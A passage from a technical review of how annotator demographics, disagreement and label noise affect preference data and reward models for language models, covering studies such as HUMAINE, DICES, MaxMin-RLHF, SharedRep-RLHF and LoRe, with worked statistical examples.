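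Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, ranked first with a probability of 95.6%. Rankings varied most between age groups. In the United States, Magistral Medium ranked first among people aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55, a smaller fall than in Britain. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found the widest differences between age groups in POPQUORN's ratings of politeness and offensiveness. However, Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis shows that group differences in the offensiveness ratings are quite uncertain.

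The age differences in HUMAINE may reflect context, because participants chose their own subjects and the statistical model has no context effects. If older people talked about health more often and one language model gave better health advice, that model would rank higher among older people even if every age group agreed about every subject. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, so the released data could support a test of this. The mix of subjects still reflects what paid participants chose to discuss, and only usage records could show how closely it matches ordinary use.

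The tie rates show which qualities people can judge in such conversations. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. A developer would need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to collect as many clear choices on safety as on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that everyday conversations seldom bring out differences in safety, and recommend scenarios designed to reveal them. Ties on the overall winner also rose with age, from 9.7% among those aged 18–34 to 12.5% among people over 55.

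### What additive effects leave out

HUMAINE's adjustments are additive, so being over 55 shifts a person's preference for a model by the same amount whether that person is Black or White, Labour or Conservative. If older Labour voters liked a model that older Conservatives disliked, the analysis could not represent that difference.

Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing tie rates across pairs of characteristics. Interactions accounted for 7% of the variation between cells for age and politics in the United States, but 41% for age and ethnicity there and 50% for politics and ethnicity in the United Kingdom. Some of this is noise. The smallest British cell, Black supporters of Reform UK, had 26 observations, so a tie rate near 10% there has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The largest interaction was 8.5 points. Tie rates are also an indirect test, since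 two groups can report ties equally often but favour opposite models.

They defend the additive model as easier to interpret and less likely to fit noise, because half the cells that combine all three characteristics have about 105 observations or fewer. They also suggest that partial pooling absorbs some of the interactions, but it can't in their equation, because the predictions stay additive however strongly the model pools the adjustments. Partial pooling could make it safer to add interactions, by shrinking poorly supported ones towards zero.

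*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, did include them. It analysed safety ratings from the DICES dataset, which covered 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The 252 raters were in the United States and India and were recruited for variety in gender, ethnicity and age. Between 60 and 104 of them judged each conversation, answering up to 24 questions about possible harms. The study counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered "unsafe" to any question.

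They compared three kinds of multilevel model. The simplest had only effects for each rater and for each conversation. The second added separate effects for ethnicity, gender, age and education. The third let the effect of ethnicity vary with the other characteristics.

Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but their combination did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. An additive model would miss this contrast because it gives all women the same adjustment. Age had a strong effect by itself, but the paper is inconsistent about whether older or younger raters gave more unsafe ratings.

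In another interaction like group B's, the context is the severity of the conversation, and a group that looks ordinary on mild conversations stands out on severe ones. The model predicted that Indigenous raters would answer "unsafe" 20% of the time on conversations that experts considered benign and 53% of the time on extremely harmful ones. For White raters, the increase was only 11 percentage points.

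That result rests on ten Indigenous raters, too few to show much about the group, however many conversations each judged. The estimate that Indigenous raters without education beyond high school were 3.1 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content has a 95% interval from 0.79 to 15.71. Adding interactions also barely improved the model's predictions. A score of fit to unseen ratings rose from −47,374 to −47,349, and the share of variation explained stayed at 60%. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that models with and without interactions predict about equally well. Their results are a good reason to include interactions in later models, but weak evidence for any particular interaction.

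In DICES, many people judged the same conversations, so differences between groups can't come from differences in topic. HUMAINE has nearly a hundred times as many people, but still has little data for estimating interactions. A typical cell that combines two characteristics has 400 to 650 comparisons spread over 28 models. With 500 comparisons, each model would appear in about 36, enough to estimate its win rate to within about 8 percentage points. There would be even less data on interactions between groups and rare contexts. If end-of-life care made up 0.5% of HUMAINE's roughly 24,000 conversations, there would be about 120 on the subject, and a group with 4% of the participants would contribute about five.

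## Reward models that share information across annotator groups

To use the multilevel models described so far, a developer must name a quality, such as frankness, on which responses differ. A neural reward model can learn thousands of features from text. It can still share information between groups, much as shrinkage does, if the developer decides which parts of the network all groups use and which belong to one group.

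### From one reward model to many

Most of a reward model's layers turn a prompt and a response into a list of features, e(x, y). The final layer, or head, turns those features into a reward. The designs below differ in how much of the model is specific to each group. Each design also has a counterpart to the between-group variance in a shrinkage model, which controls how far the group estimates can differ.

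| Design | What the developer fits for each group | What limits the differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | Nothing | Differences are fixed at zero |
| Shared layers, one head per group | A final layer | The penalty on differences between heads, and the features available |
| Mixture of shared reward functions | A few weights | The number and variety of functions |
| Separate models | Everything | Nothing |

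The link with shrinkage is exact in a simple case. Let θ be the final-layer weights that all groups share and d_g the amount by which group g's weights depart from them, so that the group's reward is (θ + d_g) · e(x, y). Training minimises

sum of the losses over all comparisons + λ × sum of |d_g|² over groups

Setting λ = 1/(2σ²) gives the most probable set of departures if they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the previous section, interactions had a standard deviation of 0.4, which corresponds to a λ of 3.125. A head with that penalty would give group B the same estimated interactions on end-of-life care as before, −0.25 from four comparisons and −1.83 from 500.

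Developers usually minimise the average loss instead of the sum, and a fixed penalty can then shrink estimates by the wrong amount. For 20,000 comparisons, the equivalent penalty is 3.125 / 20,000, or about 0.00016. Suppose the developer later collects 500,000 comparisons, 100 of them from group B on end-of-life care, and keeps the same penalty. The estimate stays at −0.25, because the group's share of the data hasn't changed. Proper shrinkage would move it to −1.50. To get that result, the developer has to reduce the penalty as the dataset grows.

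Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) show in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that when everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between people cannot beat the best achievable loss of a pooled model and generally needs more training data. When people disagree, knowing who is asking helps. On end-of-life care, always giving the franker response matches 68.2% of choices. Giving group B the less frank response raises the match to 70.2% overall, and from 25% to 75% within group B.

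Their theory also shows why the number of annotators matters. If m people make n comparisons each, the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its true loss is, with high probability, at most about

√(2g × (V_within / n + V_between) / m)

for large m. Here g depends only on the required confidence, V_within is the average variance of the loss within a person, and V_between is its variance between people. As with the clustered samples described earlier, spreading a fixed number of comparisons over more people lowers the bound. But a developer who wants to learn an individual's tastes needs several from that individual.

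### Training for the group with the lowest reward

MaxMin-RLHF, which dates from 2024, uses separate reward models to pursue the worst-off criterion. The developer sorts annotators into groups, using recorded groups or a clustering algorithm, and fits a reward model to each group's comparisons. The language model π is then trained to maximise

the lowest value, over groups g, of: average r_g(x, y) − β × (distance of π from its starting point)

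In practice, training follows the reward model of whichever group currently has the lowest average reward.

This works badly when that group is also a small minority. Its reward model is trained only on the group's own N_g comparisons, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_g. Group B supplies 800 of the 20,000 comparisons, so the error bound for its model is five times as large as for a model that could use them all. If group B is the worst-off group, training for everyone then depends on the least accurate reward model.

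*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated an early MaxMin-RLHF experiment with film reviews, in which a simulated majority liked positive reviews and a minority liked concise ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the trained model served the two groups about equally well.

Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the same goal but gives all groups a shared layer. Group g's reward is

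r_g(x, y) = e(x, y) · B w_g

The matrix B defines K shared reward functions and is fitted to everyone's comparisons. The group's own weights w_g are non-negative and add up to 1. This form also gives all groups' rewards a common zero, which the worst-off criterion needs, but only by assumption.

Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the total number of comparisons, N, instead of with N_g. This bound can't hold for an arbitrarily small group, because if a group supplied no comparisons, nothing would determine its weights, however large N was. They also find that the number of comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between that group and the next one, so halving the gap multiplies the number needed by 16.

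They tested both methods on two tasks with simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wanted concise text and the minority mostly wanted positive text. For school mathematics problems, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted answers that worked through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

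| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

In mathematics, sharing helped the minority when it had little data and hurt it slightly when it had more, as one would expect from shrinkage. Each method's answers were compared, by the minority's standard, with those of a model trained on the true rewards. When the minority's share was 5%, SharedRep-RLHF won 25% of the time and MaxMin-RLHF won 5%. When the share was 20%, SharedRep-RLHF won 23% of the time and MaxMin-RLHF won 32%.

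The results are too irregular to settle the matter. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so chance differences between training runs may be large. The source of SharedRep-RLHF's advantage is also unclear. The experiments had two groups and used two shared functions for reviews and 16 for mathematics. With at least as many functions as groups, the shared layer can give each group its own function, so it places almost no limit on how much the groups differ. If the layers below are frozen, a fully trained version should then match separate heads. The gain probably comes from some other feature of training, such as stopping before the fit is complete.

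### People as mixtures of a few reward functions

The same idea works without groups. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, treats each person's reward function as a weighted mixture of a few shared ones, an approach borrowed from film recommendation systems. "Low-rank" means that a table of every person's reward for every response can be rebuilt from these shared functions and a short list of weights for each person.

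Training fits the functions and the weights together, using comparisons that are each marked with the annotator who made them. For a new person, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only that person's weights. In the experiments, an existing reward model supplied 4,096 features for each response, so fitting a new person's reward from scratch would have required estimating 4,096 numbers. The table shows how often each method predicted new people's choices correctly.

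| Data | New people | Comparisons from each | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, with very diverse simulated users | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

Two earlier methods for personal reward models did no better than the pooled model on new people in PRISM, scoring 58.2% and 59.0%. One of them scored 70.8% on people whose comparisons were in its training data.

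A gain of ten percentage points is surprisingly large for four choices. Bose and colleagues found that accuracy rose as new people supplied more comparisons, so the new people's answers do contribute. Giving every new person the average weights would show how much of the gain comes from those answers and how much from better shared functions.

LoRe's formula for a new person also lacks a basic part of shrinkage, a pull towards the weights of a typical person. Suppose one of two shared functions gives the franker response on end-of-life care a lead of 0.85 and the other gives it a lead of −1.10. Anyone who picks the less frank response in at least three of four such comparisons gets all their weight on the second function. That would happen to 74% of group B, but also to 8% of everyone else. Since group B is only 4% of the population, nearly three-quarters of the people fitted this way would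 come from outside it. A penalty on departures from the average weights would make these estimates less extreme.

### A jury of reward models

Once the shared functions exist, adding people is cheap. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses this to keep a model up to date as a society's values change. The pipeline has three stages:

1. Learn shared reward functions and personal weights from a large set of comparisons.
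2. For each question, have a language model propose several answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. At intervals, collect a few comparisons from new people, fit their weights over the same functions, and add them to the pool of jurors.

Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a new person's weights.

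The demonstration used simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set a reward function by hand for each of six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, and weighted the functions differently for each century. The fitted reward models ranked 86–91% of answer pairs in the same order as the jurors' true rewards.

Juries of 30 then voted on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. When all jurors came from one century, the rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they agreed on one of the three questions. On gender equality, two rules picked the answer that 16th-century juries preferred, and the other two picked the 20th-century favourite. An explicit vote lets outsiders inspect how preferences are combined, but someone still has to choose the voting rule.

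Freedman also bounds how much the jury can differ from the current population. The bound is the sum of the error in fitting jurors' weights, the sampling error of a finite jury, and a term for out-of-date jurors. If values move by at most δ between collections and the jury draws equally on the last five, the third term is 2δ. Using more collections reduces the sampling error by making the jury larger, but it increases the third term because more of the jurors are out of date.

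A small group needs reserved seats on such a jury. If jurors were chosen at random, 29% of 30-person juries would have no member from group B. Even with a seat or two, group B would lose most votes to a united majority.

### Preferences that no mixture can express

A mixture of fixed reward functions can't match a group whose preferences fall outside the range those functions cover. Suppose a LoRe model has three functions, which score the franker response on end-of-life care higher than the alternative by 0.2, 0.85 and 1.5. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, every mixture gives a lead between 0.2 and 1.5, so the model predicts that between 55% and 82% of any group will choose the franker response. The true share in group B is 25%, and no number of comparisons from that group will bring the estimate down to 25% while the functions stay fixed.

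The analogy with shrinkage fails here because a Fay-Herriot estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows, while a mixture of fixed functions stays biased, like a synthetic estimate.

Freedman allows negative weights, which helps in some cases. Weights of 3 on the first function and −2 on the second give 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.85 = −1.10, which is the right value for group B. But the same weights apply in every other context, and would exaggerate any difference between the two functions there. The model can represent group B's interaction only if the shared functions already differ on end-of-life care and agree elsewhere.

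Learning such functions from a random sample barely lowers the training loss. If the model would otherwise give group B the same reward gap as the majority, correctly predicting group B's four comparisons would lower the average loss over 20,000 comparisons by less than 0.0001. With 500 comparisons from an oversample, the reduction would be about 0.01. Sharing information therefore makes oversampling more useful but does not replace it.

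In a real system, new values could appear that the six original functions can't express. Freedman's simulation could not reveal this problem because it constructed the annotators' true rewards as mixtures of those functions. The drift bound also omits the problem, because it represents each person by the closest available mixture.

A developer can restore the missing part by adding a penalised departure to each group's mixture:

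r_g(x, y) = w_g · R(x, y) + d_g · e(x, y)

where R(x, y) is the list of shared rewards. The mixture then acts as the prediction and d_g as the cell effect. With little data, the group's reward stays near the mixture, and with more data it can move away, provided that the features e(x, y) capture the relevant difference.

### Modelling who judges and who is judged

Some tasks involve a second set of groups. For example, whether a post is labeled hateful may depend on both the annotator's group and the group the post is about. A separate head for every pairing would leave many heads with almost no data.

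Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, avoid this by giving each annotator group and each target group its own small module. MTL stands for multi-task learning, which means training one network on several related tasks. Their model, SAJ-MTL, adds a vector for the annotator's group and a vector for the target's group to the features of the text, then adds the outputs of two heads:

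z = h(text) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t

score = head_a(z) + head_t(z)

Each label updates only the shared layers and the two modules involved. Because the annotator group's head also receives the target's vector, the model can represent some interactions between annotator group and target. With 20 groups of each kind, the model would need 40 modules instead of 400 separate heads.

The main test used social media posts labeled by Asian, Black, Latino and White annotators. Gupta and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the labels annotators gave to posts about their own group.

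| Model | F1, averaged over groups | Gap in recall between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| SAJ-MTL | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Annotator's group added to the text as words | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Heads for target groups only | 0.49 | 0.29 |

SAJ-MTL still had the highest F1 when a separate model predicted whom each post was about, at 0.59 against 0.49 and 0.45 for the models it was compared with. Training on individual labels worked slightly better than training on one majority label per group, which scored 0.64 in the main test.

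The results provide little evidence about very small groups, because the researchers left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people, whose cells were too sparse. Even among the remaining groups, only 621 posts about Asian people had labels from Asian annotators, and about 124 of those would fall in the test set. The recall of 0.53 for this group therefore has a standard error of at least 0.045. The published figure of 0.01 measures variation between five training runs.

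The penalty on the heads of sparse groups served the same purpose as the between-group variance, but the researchers set it at 0.005 instead of estimating it. Changing this value did not noticeably change the results, which suggests that the penalty had little effect on groups of this size.

### A prior learned from other datasets

Hierarchical Bayes uses data from the people in the study to estimate how much tastes vary. A tabular foundation model instead gets its assumptions from training on millions of synthetic tables, each with a column to predict. Given a new table of examples, it predicts the missing entries without further training.

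Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, compared hierarchical Bayes with TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, on yogurt purchases by 98 people who chose among four brands. As in preference data, each person makes a limited number of choices and tastes differ. They held out each person's last three purchases and used both methods to predict them.

Without data on who made each purchase, the best version of TabPFN predicted 48% of the brands correctly, about as many as a pooled choice model. With a column identifying the buyer and another ranking the brands by price, it reached 77.2% in 4.4 seconds, compared with 74.5% in 70.4 seconds for hierarchical Bayes. Dropping annotators' identifiers from a preference dataset rules out this kind of gain.

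| Purchases per person | People | Hierarchical Bayes | TabPFN | Earlier TabPFN, fine-tuned on these buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | 62.4% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
| 11–20 | 33 | 68.7% | 79.8% | 72.7% |
| 21–40 | 21 | 88.9% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Over 40 | 13 | 94.9% | 92.3% | 94.9% |

Hierarchical Bayes did better than the standard TabPFN for people with the shortest and longest purchase histories. When someone has made few purchases, knowing what other yogurt buyers are like helps, and fine-tuning TabPFN on those buyers gave it the same advantage. Liu and Zhang suggest that for people with histories of medium length, hierarchical Bayes pulls unusual people too far towards the average because it assumes that tastes follow a normal distribution.

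The overall difference is about eight of 294 purchases, and the winning version of TabPFN was the best of 37 variants on those same purchases. Five people account for about 91% of its lead in log-likelihood, which measures the probability a model gave to the actual choices. The two methods did equally well for the typical person. A developer would also have to turn each pair of responses into columns, such as the difference in length or frankness, before a tabular model could use them.

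### Uncertainty about a group

Hierarchical Bayes produces a range of plausible preferences for each person or group. TabPFN gives a probability for each choice but no such range, so a developer can't tell whether a prediction of 64% is based on four comparisons or 500. LoRe doesn't give a range either. Its published margins, of about one percentage point on PRISM, describe how average accuracy over hundreds of people varied between random splits of the data. SharedRep-RLHF's theory includes confidence sets, but they depend on an unspecified constant, so a developer can't turn them into an interval for group B.

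A developer can approximate an interval by keeping the shared layers fixed, resampling the group's annotators, refitting the group's weights each time, and recording how much the predictions vary. The resampling has to draw whole people instead of single comparisons, because one person's answers are correlated. The interval won't account for error from the shared functions. In the three-function example, every refit would predict a share of at least 55%, and with plenty of data the interval would be narrow and exclude the true share.

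Comparing the model's predictions with the choices of group members who were not in its training data can reveal both kinds of error. Twenty-five new annotators making 20 comparisons each would measure group B's share with a standard error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to show that a prediction of 55% is wrong if the true share is 25%.

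## Telling mistakes from real disagreement

The estimates so far treat every recorded choice as the annotator's real preference, but some choices are mistakes. Annotators misread responses, click the wrong button or stop paying attention. Label noise is recorded choices that differ from what the annotator would choose after careful thought. Disagreement is the difference that remains between annotators when each has answered without error. An item is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings. For example, a careful annotator may read "Should I tell him?" one way today and another way next week.

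One answer per item can't separate mistakes from real disagreement. Suppose 70% of group B's answers on end-of-life care favour the less frank response. This could happen if 70% of the group prefer it and nobody makes mistakes, if 75% prefer it and one answer in ten is wrong, or if the whole group prefers it and three answers in ten are wrong.

### Annotation as measurement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from psychology and survey research that treats each label as an imperfect measurement:

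recorded answer = true answer + item difficulty + annotator tendency + situational noise

For yes-or-no answers, the terms add up on the log-odds scale. Where people can reasonably hold different views, the true answer becomes a shared answer plus each annotator's stable interpretation of the item. Estimating each part requires a different kind of repetition in the data.

| Part | Example on end-of-life care | Data needed to estimate it |
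|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | The prompt doesn't say whether the patient wants to know | Several annotators per item |
| Annotator tendency | Someone usually picks the longer response | Many items per annotator, with annotators sharing items |
| Personal interpretation | Someone thinks this particular patient should be spared the details | The same annotator judging the same item again |
| Situational noise | Someone is tired | The same annotator judging the same item again |

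Estimating the last two parts requires the same data because both make a person's answer differ from what the item and the person's general habits would predict. When the person judges the item again, their interpretation of it should still affect the answer, but the earlier tiredness should not.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 items for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained why. Two months later, the same four people judged all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. Errors relative to the consensus label varied much more between items (variance 0.55) than between annotators (0.09), and ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error. Part of that increase results from the method, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items.

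The pattern reversed when an answer counted as wrong only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. Nearly all the variance was then between annotators (1.41), and the odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Annotators stood by their readings of unclear sentences even when others read them differently. However, four annotators are too few to estimate the variance between people precisely, and Chew and colleagues warn that the sources of variance are hard to separate when a dataset has few annotators or few repeats.

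Situational noise averages out only if it affects annotators independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that annotators who work under the same stressful conditions may all start to favour, for example, more comforting answers, but they have no data on this yet.

Agreement between annotators is the usual check on quality, but annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make this point in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, for which they reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They list error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity as separate sources of trouble, which often need different remedies.

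### The arithmetic of random flips

Suppose each recorded answer has a chance e of being the reverse of what the annotator prefers. If p is the true share who prefer a response, the recorded share is

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

A developer who knows e can recover p by subtracting e from the observed share and dividing by (1 − 2e). The division multiplies the variance by 1 / (1 − 2e)². The table applies this correction to 500 independent comparisons from group B, 75% of whom prefer the less frank response.

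| Flip rate | Recorded share | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of error-free comparisons | Standard error after correction, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 1.0 | 500 | 0.022 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 1.6 | 320 | 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.65 | 2.8 | 180 | 0.037 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 6.3 | 80 | 0.056 |

Flips pull every share towards one half, so preferences look weaker than they are. At a flip rate of 20%, group B's estimated reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.62. Flips also make groups look more alike. On end-of-life care, group B and everyone else differ by 45 percentage points in how often they choose the franker response. With 20% flips in both groups, the recorded difference is 27 points. If only one group has a high flip rate, perhaps because its instructions are badly translated, a difference can appear where there is none. For example, if two groups both favour frankness 70% of the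 time, but one has no flips and the other has 20%, the recorded shares would be 70% and 62%.

Correcting for the wrong rate causes its own bias. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the corrected share for group B is 0.83 instead of 0.75.

Repeated answers give a way to estimate the rate. If each answer flips independently, a person's two answers to the same comparison match with probability (1 − e)² + e². Writing a for the share of repeats that match,

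(1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. That implies a flip rate of 20%, which multiplies the variance by 2.8. With so few repeats, the true flip rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31%. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some people may have moved to a tie instead of reversing their choice.

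Not every reversal is a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices are partly random, and someone with a reward gap of 1 between two options would make the same choice twice only 61% of the time. The retest results fit this model, since people repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons where their first preference had been slight and in 34 of the other 46. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences, which gives cleaner data but drops mild preferences that people may really hold.

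### Weight on a small group magnifies its noise

The original random sample had 100 comparisons on end-of-life care, four of them from group B. If the developer gave group B half the weight in that context, each of its comparisons would count as much as 24 comparisons from anyone else. One flipped answer from group B would move the weighted share by 12.5 percentage points, while a flip outside group B would move it by half a point. At a flip rate of 20%, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the four answers is wrong.

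With 500 comparisons from group B, one flip moves the half-weighted share by only 0.1 points, but the bias from flips remains. Flips raise the group's recorded share for the franker response from 25% to 35%, which shifts the half-weighted share by 5 points. Under population weights, where group B counts for 4%, the shift would be 0.4 points. A developer who gives a small group more influence therefore has more reason to measure that group's flip rate.

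### More items or more answers per item

Answers to the same prompt form a cluster, just as answers from the same person do. A developer who wants an average over all prompts in a context, and can collect only a fixed number of answers, therefore learns more from answers to new prompts than from second answers to the same ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt, that labelling more items can be the better use of a large budget under certain assumptions about binary comparisons.

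Collecting several answers per prompt makes sense when prompts are expensive to find. If finding a prompt costs as much as four answers and a quarter of the variance lies between prompts, applying the earlier formula for comparisons per person to prompts gives about 3.5 answers per prompt. Several answers also make sense when the goal is to measure the spread of opinion. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how many raters a reliable test needs. Once the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item on one measure rose from 40 to 100 in the DICES safety data and from 9 to 20 in a toxicity dataset.

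*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide opinion. But the paper's models for predicting disagreement often underestimated opposition on the most divisive items, so relying on them would leave those items with too few annotators.

Adding annotators at random does little to reveal the opinions of a very small group. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating noise from disagreement between known subgroups. In simulations with 10% spam and minorities of 10% to 50%, the method needed more annotations per item to recover the opinions of smaller minorities. Group B is smaller than any of these minorities, so even with 15 random annotators on an item, there would be a 54% chance that none belonged to it.

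When each person makes many comparisons, having them repeat a few reduces the effective sample size only slightly. In the plan where 25 members of group B make 20 comparisons each, with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, using four of the 20 as repeats would lower the effective sample size from 104 to 100. The group's flip rate could then be estimated from 100 repeats with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because only 25 people supply them.

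### The dispute over filtering annotators

Many developers remove annotators whose answers look unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether answers reflect preferences at all before combining them. They draw on a 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart.

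They looked for similar behaviour in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated three pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request in different words, and 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

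They then split the PluriHarms annotators at the median of an inconsistency score and simulated majority votes by panels of five. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the mean rating by over 13 points. The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, so the two groups' ratings differ on average, not only in random noise.

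These figures are weaker evidence for filtering than they appear:

- The score does not measure whether people repeat themselves. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 would count as inconsistent.
- The filter removes half of the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones.
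- The 13 points are the difference between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall mean by about half as much.
- The detailed results list 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. Any filter that favours stricter or more lenient raters would flip some labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model.

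Filtering can remove minorities from the data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that raising standard agreement scores requires removing divergent annotators or labels. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several ways of detecting spam on subjective tasks. Many were about equally accurate at finding spammers, but some were far more likely to remove honest annotators who disagreed. With most methods, removing more people narrowed the range of opinion without catching spam more accurately.

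An agreement filter would fail badly in the running example. Suppose each annotator judges 20 pairs on end-of-life care, and the developer keeps those who match the majority's choice at least half the time. If every annotator chooses the franker response at their group's average rate, the filter keeps 1% of group B and 98% of everyone else. It also keeps 59% of people who click at random, because they match the majority more often than a careful member of group B does.

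Checking whether annotators repeat their own earlier choices is a better test, since a careful member of group B would mostly do so and a random clicker would do so only half the time. However, *Balancing Quality and Variation* reports that spammers on subjective tasks are often less random than honest annotators, because some always give the same answer. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response would pass a retest unless the developer swapped the two sides. A person who misunderstands the task in the same way every time would also pass.

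Measuring one person's consistency takes many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. Even with 15 repeats, the measured rate for an annotator who truly repeats 68% of choices would have a standard error of 12 points. If each person makes only 20 comparisons, the developer can estimate a flip rate for the whole group but can't reliably identify individuals to remove.

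### Contested labels in training

A developer can keep annotators' disagreement in the training data instead of removing annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three ways of training on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half. In 42.6% of the test posts with disagreement, the split was only between hate speech and offensive.

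One model learned the majority label. A second learned soft labels, which record a two-to-one split as 0.67 and 0.33. A third had a separate head for each of 106 annotators and averaged the heads' predictions when it classified a new post.

| Result | Majority label | Soft labels | Annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
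| Accuracy, posts with disagreement | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, offensive posts with disagreement | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training can't fix contested labels and that developers should improve the annotation instead, for example by using a graded scale of harm. But accuracy against a single label is a poor measure here. On a two-to-one split, even the three annotators match the majority only two-thirds of the time, so a model that represents the minority well would score lower. Averaging the heads also merges the views the model learned separately. The other two models' lower confidence is a gain because it could help a moderator find contested posts.

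The study also uses the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels to test whether the splits are careless errors. When one annotator chose hate speech and another chose offensive, their highlighted words overlapped about as much (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) as when two annotators agreed (0.57). Some highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This suggests that they had read the same content but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech. Each post has only three labels, and no annotator labeled the same post twice, so nobody can tell whether a particular dissenter misread it.

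In their study of gender-related prompts, discussed earlier, Ali and colleagues varied both the annotator group and how they handled disagreement. They fine-tuned seven models with DPO and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046.

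The handling of disagreement had larger effects. The raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, with about three ratings for each.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating per response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

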